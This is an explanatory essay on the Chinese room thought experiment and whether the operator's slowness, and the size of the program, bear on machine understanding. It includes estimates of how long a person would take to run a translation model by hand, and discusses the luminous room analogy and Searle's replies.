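# Whether speed and complexity matter to machine understanding: the dispute over the slow operator in the Chinese room

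## The Chinese room and the objection from speed

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published the Chinese room, a thought experiment about machines and understanding, in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following instructions in English. Searle argued that this person could give answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding them. He concluded that a computer running the same instructions as a program would understand no more than the person does.

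Some critics of the Chinese room point out that a person with pencil and paper works far more slowly than a computer, and that instructions good enough for conversation would fill far more pages than a reader is likely to picture. Some of them conclude that the scene is impossible, others that it misleads us, and others that so slow a system could not have a mind. Philosophers on the other side, including several who reject Searle's conclusion, think that speed has nothing to do with understanding.

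Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against what he named *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, in the sense in which a person understands a story. He had no quarrel with what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for testing theories of the mind. He also accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, distinguished whether a machine can think from whether it could think just by virtue of running a program, and he answered "no" only to the second question.

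Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A human reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger would infer that he did not. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants. Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, and added that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's system.

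### The scene, step by step

The person in the room, the *operator*, reads English but no Chinese, so Chinese characters are squiggles to him. He has stacks of Chinese writing, pencils, scratch paper and a *rulebook* in English. When a sheet of characters comes in, he compares the first character with the shapes in the rulebook until he finds a match, then follows the rule beside it. In Searle's own very simple example, the operator writes "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle". A more elaborate rule might require him to copy a certain mark into his notes, turn to another page and, if the same mark already appears in the notes, fetch a particular sheet from the stacks. He continues, adding to his notes and consulting them, until a rule requires him to copy out a string of characters and pass it out of the room.

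Unknown to the operator, the people outside call one batch of the writing a script (the general information about restaurants), another a story, and another the questions. They call the sheets he passes out answers, and the rulebook the program. Searle also supposes that the operator gets stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To a reader outside, the Chinese and English answers are equally good. But the operator knows that the English story is about a hamburger, and does not know what the Chinese one is about.

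The operator compares, copies and stores Chinese symbols according to their shape, which is called *symbol manipulation*. A *program* is a set of instructions for such work, complete enough to be followed without knowing what the symbols mean. Philosophers call the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them *syntax*, and the meaning of symbols *semantics*. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals" and prints "4" has followed rules about shapes, and Searle held that the computer does not know that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

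Searle later turned this contrast into an argument from axioms, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. The argument is that programs are syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds. Speed appears nowhere in the argument. But the usual reason for believing that syntax is not enough for semantics is the room itself, so anyone who distrusts the thought experiment because it is slow has a reason to distrust that axiom too.

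The idea that a person can take a computer's place predates Searle. In 1948, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote of a "paper machine", a program in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote a chess program of this kind, whose operator need not know how to play chess or even that the marks he writes down are chess moves. In *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper.

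Turing used the clerk to show what machines can do, while Searle used him to show that they lack understanding. Time matters more in Searle's argument because the clerk works more slowly than the machine and may never finish what it does. Turing's argument avoids this problem, since a machine that works faster than the clerk can still do everything he does.

### The argument and the word "could"

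In its short form, which follows the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
- I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Strong AI is the claim that anything running the program understands, so a single exception refutes it. Searle offers the operator as that exception. Nobody has ever run such a program by hand, so he has to rely on the claim that somebody could.

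The word has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a real person, with a human lifespan and memory, would manage the job. Searle sometimes wrote as if he meant this, as when he argued that whatever principles go into the computer will not suffice, "since a human will be able to follow the formal principles without understanding anything". Elsewhere he claimed less. When some opponents imagined a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, he answered that a man could "in principle" carry out all the firings in his imagination. In his reply to the first commentators, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote only that it "would be possible" for an agent to run the program and lack the right kind of mental state.

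The theory of computation lends the weak reading some support. In their 1990 reply to Searle in Scientific American, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland drew on its result that an ordinary digital computer can compute any rule-governed function, given the right program, a large enough memory and sufficient time. A person with paper can perform the same elementary steps, so he can reach the same answers if he has the right program, enough paper and enough time. The result establishes which answers can be reached but sets no limit on how long they take. The philosopher Mark Sprevak, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, disputes even this, objecting to the assumption that any system, including Searle in the room, can run any program.

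The weak reading looks sufficient for Searle's purpose. If running the program is by itself enough for understanding, it is enough in imaginary cases as well as real ones. A supporter of strong AI who replies that it is enough unless the runner is very slow has added a condition that was not in the original view.

The delay does undermine one detail of the scene. Searle supposes that people outside the room cannot distinguish the operator's answers from those of native speakers. This can be true of the written text, but hardly of a conversation with such long delays. In Turing's test, an interrogator puts written questions to a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Turing's sample respondent takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and fifteen to choose a chess move. An interrogator who waited a year for each reply would not take the operator for an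 ordinary Chinese speaker, however good the Chinese. The reader must either imagine a superhumanly fast operator or ignore the delay, and Searle does not say which.

The most common reply to Searle, the *systems reply*, does not depend on speed. It holds that the operator is one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the notes and the stacks of writing, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered with a variant, the *memorising operator*, who learns the rulebook and the data by heart, does every step in his head and can leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and Searle claimed that he still understands no Chinese. Whether his lack of understanding shows that the system lacks it too is a separate dispute. The variant makes the scenario even harder to accept for critics who doubt that a person could run the program, because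 the operator must now memorise material he could previously look up.

### Three different claims

A critic who says the room is too slow or too simple may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

The *feasibility claim* is that no human could run the program, so the premise that one could is either false or true in so remote a sense that it proves nothing. Suppose a man says he could count every grain of sand on a beach, one at a time, and not be bored at the end. He would die long before he finished, so his remark about boredom describes nothing that will ever happen. To support the feasibility claim, a critic needs to do the arithmetic, using the number of steps in the program, the seconds per step, and the size of the rulebook.

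The *evidential claim* is that the slowness and simplicity of the scene make our intuitions about it unreliable. Somebody who watches a bean shoot for one minute sees nothing move, but a speeded-up film shows it swinging round and climbing its pole. Likewise, a reader who pictures one man leafing through one book may find no understanding there because the picture is too slow and too small to show any. The claim is about human judgement, and its defenders have to show both that our verdicts about minds shift with tempo and detail and that the verdict on the slow case is the mistaken one.

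The *constitutive claim* is that adequate speed or complexity is part of what understanding or intelligence is. Speed is part of catching a ball in this sense. A fielder who works out exactly where the ball will come down, but finishes the calculation an hour after it has landed, has missed the ball rather than caught it slowly. The dispute is over whether understanding a sentence is like catching a ball in this respect, and the example cannot settle that.

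These claims bear on different parts of Searle's argument. The feasibility claim contradicts his premise that the operator could run the program. Someone who makes the evidential claim can accept that premise, but asks what justifies Searle's conclusion that no understanding results. Someone who applies the constitutive claim to speed agrees with Searle that the room does not understand, but attributes this to its slowness.

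A critic who makes speed a part of understanding gives up strong AI as Searle defined it and defends a related view, that a mind needs the right program running fast enough. The room and the fast computer run the same program. If the computer understands and the room does not, the program alone cannot have made the difference, which is what Searle set out to prove. He had already argued that the physical properties of a particular machine are irrelevant to the program, because the same program can always run on something that lacks them. His examples included water pipes and a computer, described by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A supporter of strong AI can still appeal to complexity, because a program is equally complex whoever runs it, and can say that complexity is part of what makes a program the right one.

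The claims are also independent of one another. The philosopher Tim Maudlin concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia groups him with the psychologist Steven Pinker among critics who think that the slowness of the scene interferes with our judgement and that the room may understand Chinese whatever we feel about it. One can therefore accept the evidential claim and reject the constitutive one. One can also coherently do the opposite, trusting the intuition completely and holding that the slow room seems mindless because its slowness makes it mindless.

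The feasibility claim, that no human could run the room by hand in a lifetime, is separate from the constitutive claim, that understanding requires a certain speed. A defender of Searle can admit that nobody would live to finish the first answer and still maintain that an operator who did live long enough would have learned no Chinese. If a drug made the operator as fast as a computer, the feasibility claim would no longer hold, and people would still disagree about whether the room understood. A calculation showing that the operator needs centuries supports the feasibility claim, but it does not support the constitutive claim unless somebody also shows that centuries are too long for understanding.

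### Understanding, intelligence, quick wits and consciousness

Part of the disagreement comes from a change of subject. Searle's 1980 claim was about *understanding*, and his examples concern knowing what words mean. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he wrote that the computer's understanding is not partial; "it is zero". It seems possible to understand words in this sense even very slowly. Someone who works through a German newspaper with a dictionary, at a paragraph an hour, has understood each paragraph by the time he finishes it.

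*Intelligence* is a wider and more practical notion than understanding, and the best-known case for speed concerns intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a creature which cannot work out the relevant facts about its changing surroundings in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it may be. *Quick-wittedness* includes speed by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates both notions from understanding by arguing that if we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that would show nothing about our own ability to understand the languages we speak. This example shows that being slower than somebody else does not rule out understanding, but it leaves open whether some pace is too slow for any understanding at all.

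Searle himself helped bring *consciousness*, the having of experiences, into the argument. By 2010 he was stating his conclusion as one about both consciousness and *intentionality*, the property of being about something that thoughts have. The encyclopedia points out that the original argument does not directly support this restatement. Someone who rejects Searle's link between the two may hold that a program can create understanding without creating experience. Searle would disagree, since according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he identified genuine intentionality with conscious intentionality.

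Maudlin wrote mainly about conscious experience, while Dennett's point about speed concerned intelligence. A very slow system could have experiences and still be, for every practical purpose, stupid, so the two positions conflict only where both men are talking about thinking or understanding as such.

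## How long a person would take to run a translation program by hand

Testing the feasibility claim requires a particular program whose steps can be counted. Searle meant his argument to cover programs that nobody had yet written, and translation programs now exist. The amount of arithmetic they do is easy to estimate, and live speech sets a clear standard for how fast they have to run.

A modern translation program is usually a neural language model. It consists mostly of stored numbers, called *parameters*, which its developers have adjusted by training it on large amounts of text. To translate a sentence, it turns each word or piece of a word, called a *token*, into a list of numbers, multiplies these by parameters and adds up the products. It then passes the results through a series of layers that repeat this kind of arithmetic. The final result is a score for every token it might write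 next. It writes one with a high score and repeats the procedure for the next token.

The operator could do all this with pencil and paper. His rulebook would contain the parameters, a table for turning characters into numbers, and instructions for the arithmetic. He would spend almost all of his time multiplying and adding rather than looking at characters.

### The calculation

Most such models use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per token is roughly twice the number of parameters. Suppose the operator needs ten seconds for each operation and never stops to eat or sleep.

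A model with 65 million parameters, the size of a well-known translation model that Google researchers published in 2017, does about 130 million operations per token. At ten seconds per operation, the operator would need 1.3 billion seconds, or about 41 years, for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, does 14 billion operations per token, and the operator would need about 4,400 years.

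That is the time for one token, and he has to process the tokens he receives as well as those he writes. With the larger model, translating a ten-token sentence into ten tokens would take him nearly 90,000 years.

People speak at roughly three tokens a second, so an operator running the larger model would be about 420 billion times too slow to keep up with live speech, and one running the smaller model about 4 billion times too slow. Simultaneous interpreters usually run a few seconds behind the speaker, and speech translation systems now have similar delays, but the operator would not finish his first multiplication in three seconds.

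Several of these assumptions are rough. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones. It also overstates the work of the 2017 model, because each token passes through either the part of the network that reads the sentence or the part that writes the translation, not both. Such corrections might halve or double the result, but it would have to change by a factor of billions for the operator to keep up with a speaker.

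The ten seconds per operation matter more. Most people would need closer to a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. Someone very gifted at arithmetic would be faster, but would still be limited by how quickly a person can write down results. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where a bit is a single choice between two possibilities. At that rate, the operator needs about 1.6 seconds to write each result as a 16-bit number, however fast he does the arithmetic.

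| Time per operation | Time per token, 65 million parameters | Time per token, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 250 years | 27,000 years |
| 10 seconds | 41 years | 4,400 years |
| 1.6 seconds | 6.6 years | 710 years |

Even at the fastest of these rates, the short sentence and its translation would take about 14,000 years with the larger model.

Employing more people would save time. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the story among the forerunners of the Chinese room. The story gives an early figure for how long translation by hand would take, though the students translate only one sentence and nobody is waiting for the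 result.

At ten seconds an operation, a crowd of that size would complete about two million operations in four hours. The smaller model requires 65 times as many operations for a single token, so the students would need about eleven days per token. A much larger crowd would still be too slow for speech, because each layer of the model needs the results of the previous layer. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has about thirty layers. If each layer required only ten steps in sequence, a token would take fifty minutes, however many people took part.

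### Older estimates based on the brain

Philosophers complained about the room's slowness long before such models existed, usually comparing it with the speed of the brain. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) reported the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's calculation that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At ten seconds an operation, the operator would need about 320 million years to match one second of this activity.

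Other critics wrote that the operator would probably take millions of years to answer a simple question. That is about right if his program simulates a brain. At one lower estimate of the brain's speed, 100 billion operations a second, he would need about 32,000 years to work through one second of thought by hand, and nearly a million years to answer a question that a person considers for half a minute.

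Estimates of the brain's speed are uncertain. The two above differ by a factor of 10,000, and Dennett thought even Sejnowski's might be orders of magnitude too low if each neuron computes with the molecules inside it. He called this idea speculative, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron could not use such fast molecular processing because the results would spread through the cell too slowly.

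The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, enlarged the room to hold a hundred trillion people who jointly simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker. If each person took ten seconds per operation, they would perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which is still a hundredth of Sejnowski's figure.

Running a language model takes far less computation than simulating a brain. To keep up with speech, the model with 7 billion parameters performs about 42 billion operations a second, which is far more than a person could do by hand but some 24,000 times fewer than Sejnowski's figure for the brain. The comparison is loose, since an operation in a brain may not correspond to an operation in a computer. But critics who assumed that fluent language would require as much computation as the whole brain performs seem to have greatly overestimated the operator's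 task, at least for translation.

Sejnowski's figures also suggest that speed was not the main obstacle to machine translation in the 1980s. He estimated that the brain was 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the day, which implies that those computers performed about ten billion operations a second. The smaller translation model needs about 400 million a second for live speech. On these figures, the fastest machines of 1987 could have run it if anyone had known what numbers to put into it.

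### How much the operator would have to store

Searle's original operator has books and paper, so he does not need to remember the program. If a page holds a thousand parameters, the smaller model fills 130 volumes of 500 pages each, and the larger model fills 14,000. That is a fair-sized library, far smaller than the filing cabinets of astronomical proportions that some critics have described. A different kind of program, a lookup table with a ready-made answer for every possible input, would need storage on that scale.

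Scratch paper is a bigger problem. With the larger model, an operator who kept every intermediate result, at a thousand to the page, would fill 14 million pages for each token. He would have to erase old results and reuse the paper.

The memorising operator has no paper, so he must hold the whole model in his head. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model comes to about a billion bits and the larger one to 112 billion. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. To learn the smaller model by heart, the operator would therefore have to memorise about as much again as he had learned in his whole life, and the larger model would require more than a hundred times as much.

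This comparison is less certain than the one about time. Estimates based on the number of connections between neurons put the capacity of human memory far higher than Landauer's method does. Engineers can also store each parameter in four bits, with some loss of quality, which would shrink the smaller model to about a quarter of Landauer's total. A prodigy might then be able to memorize it, but he would have to learn 65 million meaningless numbers without a mistake and keep track of his place in a calculation of 130 million steps. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, memorizing the 16-bit version of the smaller model would take him more than three years without sleep, and the larger one would take about 350 years.

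### The small programs that Searle had in view

Schank's programs were tiny by comparison. They could answer only a few questions about what had happened in a restaurant, all in the third person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and their programmers had built the rules and the database by hand. If such a program needed 10,000 steps to answer a question, an operator who took ten seconds a step would finish in about 28 hours. A million steps would take him less than four months.

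Searle's premise that a human could run the program may well be true for a program of this size. The objection that running it by hand is infeasible has no force here, and a real person could report, as Searle's operator does, that he understands nothing of the story. Many of Searle's opponents would accept this report and its consequence. The philosopher Andy Clark, for example, agreed that a computer running Schank's program does not know anything about restaurants in the sense of understanding them.

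A program like Schank's, which answers a few questions about hamburgers, could not pass for a Chinese speaker in open conversation. Searle wanted his conclusion to apply to programs that could, but he could not point to a real person running one by hand. Readers who find the scene easy to picture are probably imagining a program closer to Schank's than to a model with billions of parameters.

### The reply that he could do it in principle

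If Searle's premise is about a real person with a human lifespan, it is false for programs that translate or converse well, because the calculation shows that no one would live long enough to finish a sentence by hand.

Defenders of Searle answer that "could" means "could in principle". Dennett, who opposed the argument, explains the phrase fairly elsewhere in his essay: "in principle (that is, if time were no object)". On that reading, an operator could work for 90,000 years, and he would learn no more about Chinese from his last multiplication than from his first.

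Operators could work in shifts and hand on their notes, so nobody would need to live that long. With the larger model, about 110 people in succession, each working for forty years without rest, could produce one token. Each would have an ordinary lifespan and an ordinary mind, and could truthfully say that he had learned no Chinese. But no single person would have run the program, so Searle could no longer say that *he* could run it without understanding. A supporter of the systems reply will add that nobody would expect one operator out of a hundred to understand what they all produce together.

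The feasibility claim weakens Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the operator memorises the program, more than it weakens the room as he first described it. Searle proposed to test any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked on its principles. The test works only if we can say what the imagined person would understand. We can reasonably think we know this for an operator with books and paper, who differs from us in lifespan and patience. It is much less clear that we know it for an operator who holds a hundred times more than Landauer's estimate of human memory and retrieves any of 7 billion numbers without error, because his mind is quite unlike ours.

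### Whether the operator runs the same program

In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, Sprevak (2007) objects to the "in principle" reply on different grounds, arguing that Searle falsely assumes the room can run any program. Searle bases this assumption on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Sprevak argues that the thesis does not support the assumption.

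The thesis concerns which results a machine can reach, and different programs can reach the same results. One program may sort a list of names by swapping neighbours until they are in order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Similarly, the room might give all the computer's answers while running a different program. Sprevak concludes that one can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. *Kineska soba i identitet programa* (The Chinese room and program identity) points out that Sprevak is unusual among Searle's critics because he agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room at all.

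Sprevak's objection, if sound, holds even if the operator has unlimited time and paper. How far it applies to the translation model depends on what makes two programs the same. The operator multiplies the same numbers by the same parameters, layer by layer, and gets the same intermediate results as the computer. That looks like running the same program, and a critic who denies it has to say what the operator leaves out.

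The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami has argued that the room cannot do everything a digital computer can, such as tell the time. If somebody asks the operator what time it is, his answer will be thousands of years out of date when he passes it through the door. A computer with a clock can answer correctly. But a critic who makes prompt answers part of the program is defending the constitutive claim, not just the feasibility claim.

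### Damper's complaint about science fiction

In *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, first presented at a conference in 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper was surprised that so few commentators had discussed whether anyone could do what Searle proposes. The exception he named was the philosopher Jack Copeland, who had written in 1993 of the scenario's "built-in absurdity". Damper also complained that no program able to pass for a Chinese speaker existed or was close to existing. He thought Searle's assumption that there could be one amounted to "science fiction", and he doubted that anyone could learn from such a fanciful idea.

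The second complaint has lost most of its force because programs that converse and translate fluently have been in wide use since late 2022. It was also weaker than it looked, because Searle's argument does not need the program to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the premise "there is a program" can be read as "there could be a program", and that Damper reconstructed the argument in 2006 in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The first complaint is stronger now than when Damper made it, since anyone can take a working program and calculate how much longer than a human life its steps would take by hand.

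Damper anticipated the objection that physicists also use impossible thought experiments, such as Albert Einstein's chase after a beam of light. Damper answered that this was a matter of degree. Astronomers were close to being able to test Einstein's predictions by observing binary stars and eclipses, but he did not expect anyone ever to test Searle's. He thought the argument might do some good if philosophers replaced Chinese with a task closer to what programs could already do, as Roland Puccetti had done in 1980 with a room that plays chess.

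Einstein's scene and Searle's also differ in a way that does not depend on how soon a test might come. Einstein could use physical theories to work out what would follow if someone caught up with the light. In Searle's scene, one can use the theory of computation to work out from the program and the question exactly what the operator will have written after 90,000 years. But there is no comparable theory for working out whether he, or the whole system of operator and books, would understand it, so Searle relies on his own judgement of the scene.

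## The case that slowness misleads our intuitions

People judge whether something has a mind partly by its behaviour, and almost everything they have learned to recognise as a mind works at roughly their own pace. Critics who make the evidential claim think this makes the Chinese room an unreliable test, because understanding could be happening there too slowly for a reader to recognise it. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment about a man with a magnet.

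### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, constructed an argument with the same form as Searle's and a conclusion that everyone now knows to be false. They set it in the 1860s, shortly after the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves, which spread outwards when someone shakes an electric charge or a magnet. An opponent of Maxwell could have argued as follows:

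- Electricity and magnetism are forces.
- The essential property of light is luminance.
- Forces by themselves do not make up luminance and are not enough to produce it.
- Therefore electricity and magnetism do not make up light and are not enough to produce it.

The opponent's argument follows Searle's argument from axioms line by line, replacing programs with forces, minds with light and meaning with luminance. To support the third line, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But anyone who has played with magnets knows that the room stays pitch-black. The opponent finds it inconceivable that just moving forces around could make light.

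The opponent describes the room correctly. The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but nobody can see by them because he moves the magnet far too slowly. Red light oscillates about 450 trillion times a second. If the man pumps once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, three-quarters of the way to the Moon, while the human eye responds only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The waves are also extremely weak. Even turned end over end, which radiates more than pumping, a small, strong magnet making one turn a second would need roughly two thousand years to give off the energy of one photon of red light, the smallest amount that light of that colour can carry.

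In the story, Maxwell knows roughly what is wrong but cannot convince anyone. He says the magnet's frequency is too low by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>. His opponent answers that frequency is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything light requires on Maxwell's own theory. Maxwell then says that the room is full of luminance too feeble to see, and the audience laughs at him.

Churchland and Churchland modelled the opponent's impatience on Searle's. They report that Searle considers speed strictly irrelevant, since a slow thinker is still a thinker and the room contains everything that strong AI regards as essential to thought. The magnet example shows that this reasoning is incomplete. The dark room contains everything essential to electromagnetic waves, and the waves themselves, but a person standing in it would not necessarily notice them.

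On their account, Maxwell can only insist that the third line assumes what the opponent set out to prove, that the dark room demonstrates nothing about the nature of light, and that only further research can settle the matter. They recommend the same answer to defenders of strong AI. In their view, Searle's axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has little reason to grant the axiom. They also recall earlier failures of imagination. The philosopher George Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in air could be enough for sound, and some people in the twentieth century still could not imagine that inanimate matter, however organised, could be enough for life.

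Maxwell's equations gave a speed for electromagnetic waves that matched the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s, the German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced waves whose frequency was far too low to see and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. Nobody has an instrument that could detect understanding in a slow system in the same way.

Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. Their doubts came from what they had seen rule-following programs fail to do, and they expected more from machines built like networks of neurons. They therefore used the luminous room to question whether Searle had proved his conclusion about the Chinese room, even though they accepted it.

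### Changing one feature at a time

If something about the scene distorts our judgement, one way to find out what it is would be to change the scene piece by piece. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested this in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology that he edited with Dennett and that reprinted Searle's paper. Searle reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, where he noted that the editors had followed all but one of the 27 pieces with "reflections" of their own. In the reflections on the Chinese room, Hofstadter treated Searle's scene as one setting of a machine with five knobs, which control:

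- the material of the simulation, such as neurons, water pipes or paper;
- how finely the simulation imitates a brain, from the level of particles up to the level of ideas;
- its physical size;
- the size and nature of the operator, whom Hofstadter called a demon;
- the speed at which the operator works, from millions of steps in a microsecond to one every few seconds.

Searle chose to imagine a human being working slowly on paper in a room, at a coarse level of detail. The philosopher John Haugeland instead imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer signal to one another, and a tiny, immensely fast demon who darts about her brain and triggers each neuron when its neighbours would have. Few readers would deny that she understands what she hears just because the demon does not. We naturally take the operator's point of view in Searle's scene, because he is our size and works at our pace,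 but hardly anyone thinks of taking the demon's.

The comparison does not isolate speed, because Haugeland also replaced the paper with real neurons. A cleaner test would change only the speed of the operator in Searle's room. An operator working 420 billion times faster could run the larger translation model at the pace of speech. The pages would be a blur, and people outside the door could have an ordinary conversation with whatever is inside.

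A reader may well hesitate longer before saying that nothing in the faster room understands Chinese, but will not hesitate about the operator. However fast he works, he has no means of finding out what a squiggle stands for. Searle bases his argument on the operator's ignorance, so the evidential claim helps only a critic who also thinks that the whole system could understand something its operator does not.

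Such a critic's best support comes from applying the same test to something that certainly understands. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He said the visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a visitor to an equally enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of chemicals between neurons. Leibniz concluded that no machine has perception. Searle holds that brains cause minds, so he cannot draw that conclusion and has to say that the visitor to the brain has missed something.

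Slowness can hide a mind in the same way. If a Chinese speaker's brain ran 420 billion times slower than normal, a one-millisecond nerve impulse would last thirteen years, and a three-second sentence would take 40,000 years. Someone who watched one neuron for a lifetime would probably not see it fire. He would find no trace of understanding, however well the person had understood Chinese at normal speed, so he would learn nothing about whether understanding is present. The example does not establish that the slowed speaker still understands, and anyone who considers speed part of understanding would deny that the speaker does.

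### Pinker on the word "understanding"

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker took the luminous room to be mainly about speed. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that the thought experiment slows the magnet's waves until people no longer see them as light, and that readers may then wrongly conclude that fast waves cannot be light either. He argued that Searle has likewise slowed the program's steps so much that people do not recognise the result as understanding, because the understanding they are used to happens far more quickly.

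Pinker also thought that Searle was merely exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and that nothing of scientific interest was at stake. This criticism fits badly with the comparison to light. If slowness hides understanding from us, our intuition is wrong about the room. But if slowness only takes the room outside the conditions in which English speakers use the word, a reader who says that the room does not understand is speaking correctly.

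Facts about how people use the word "understand" can also support Searle's position. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who accepted Searle's conclusion about the room, complained that people who say it understands Chinese have stretched the word too far. He and Pinker could agree completely about how English speakers use the word, but they would still disagree over whether a theory of the mind has to respect that usage.

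To show how unreliable such intuitions are, Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think because our heads are full of meat. The story gives us reason to doubt confident claims about which materials can support a mind, but it has no bearing on speed, since the aliens would have the same doubts if we thought twice as fast.

### Searle's reply

Searle answered the luminous room in the same issue of Scientific American. He wrote that arguments from analogy are weak unless the two cases really are alike, and he thought these were not. Physicists explain light by causes "right down to the ground", whereas symbols, as symbols, have no physical powers. They can only bring about the next step of a program when a machine is running it. In 1864, further research might have revealed unknown properties of electromagnetic waves, but 0s and 1s have only abstract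 properties, which everyone already knows.

When Searle restated the luminous room analogy, he described somebody shaking a bar magnet in a dark room and producing no visible light. He left out the most important detail, the frequency of the shaking, and did not discuss the suggestion that his own room is too slow. He may have felt no need to, because if symbols cannot produce meaning, moving them faster will not change that.

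Searle anticipated the objection that every real computer is a physical object. His own computers gave off heat and made humming noises, and he saw no logical reason why a computer could not also give off consciousness, though he considered the idea scientifically out of the question. But that consciousness would come from the hardware, which is irrelevant according to strong AI. Searle argued that his critics' comparison with the magnet therefore fails if they treat the program as abstract, since an abstract program has no causal powers, and no longer supports strong AI if they treat the program as physical.

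Searle also denied that his case depends on common-sense intuition. He considered it a logical truth that uninterpreted symbols are not mental contents, and supported this with a new example. In it, the operator grows bored and decides to treat the Chinese characters as moves in a game of chess, while an onlooker at the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. The operator shuffles the symbols the same way in every case, so Searle asked which meaning the system is supposed to produce.

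This example matters for the evidential claim because it would work just as well with an operator a billion times faster, so a critic cannot dismiss it by pointing out that the room is slow. It might still fail because a long conversation in Chinese about hamburgers is most unlikely to amount to a legal game of chess under any simple scheme of translation, even though the operator can easily announce that one character stands for a bishop's move. Searle could answer that some sufficiently contrived scheme will always turn the conversation into a legal game. The two sides would then be arguing about which interpretations count, rather than about the operator's speed.

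Searle's remaining complaint was that his critics had misread strong AI as the claim that computers might turn out to think. The view he attacked is that a computer with the right program must think, because there is nothing more to thinking than running such a program. He described that view correctly, but Maxwell's hypothesis was just as strong. If light is electromagnetic waves, as Maxwell suggested, then the right waves cannot occur without light. A claim can be that strong and still be impossible to settle without more evidence, and an opponent who insisted on deciding in 1864 from the dark room alone would have wrongly rejected Maxwell's hypothesis.

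### Whether a running program has causal powers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett, Margaret Boden, David Chalmers and David Cole among those who argued, against Searle, that a computer running a program is more than syntax. A program on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even the addition of two numbers. In a running machine, voltages change other voltages, which the programmer describes as 1s and 0s.

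Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is obvious, because a cook who carries out a recipe physically changes the flour and butter.

The parody shows that something abstract can guide a physical process with real effects, but it leaves Searle an easy reply. A cake is crumbly because of its ingredients, and a cook who followed the same steps with sand and glue would not make a cake. Searle thinks minds depend on the brain's chemistry in much the same way. Unlike a recipe, which specifies its ingredients, a program can run on anything that carries out its steps.

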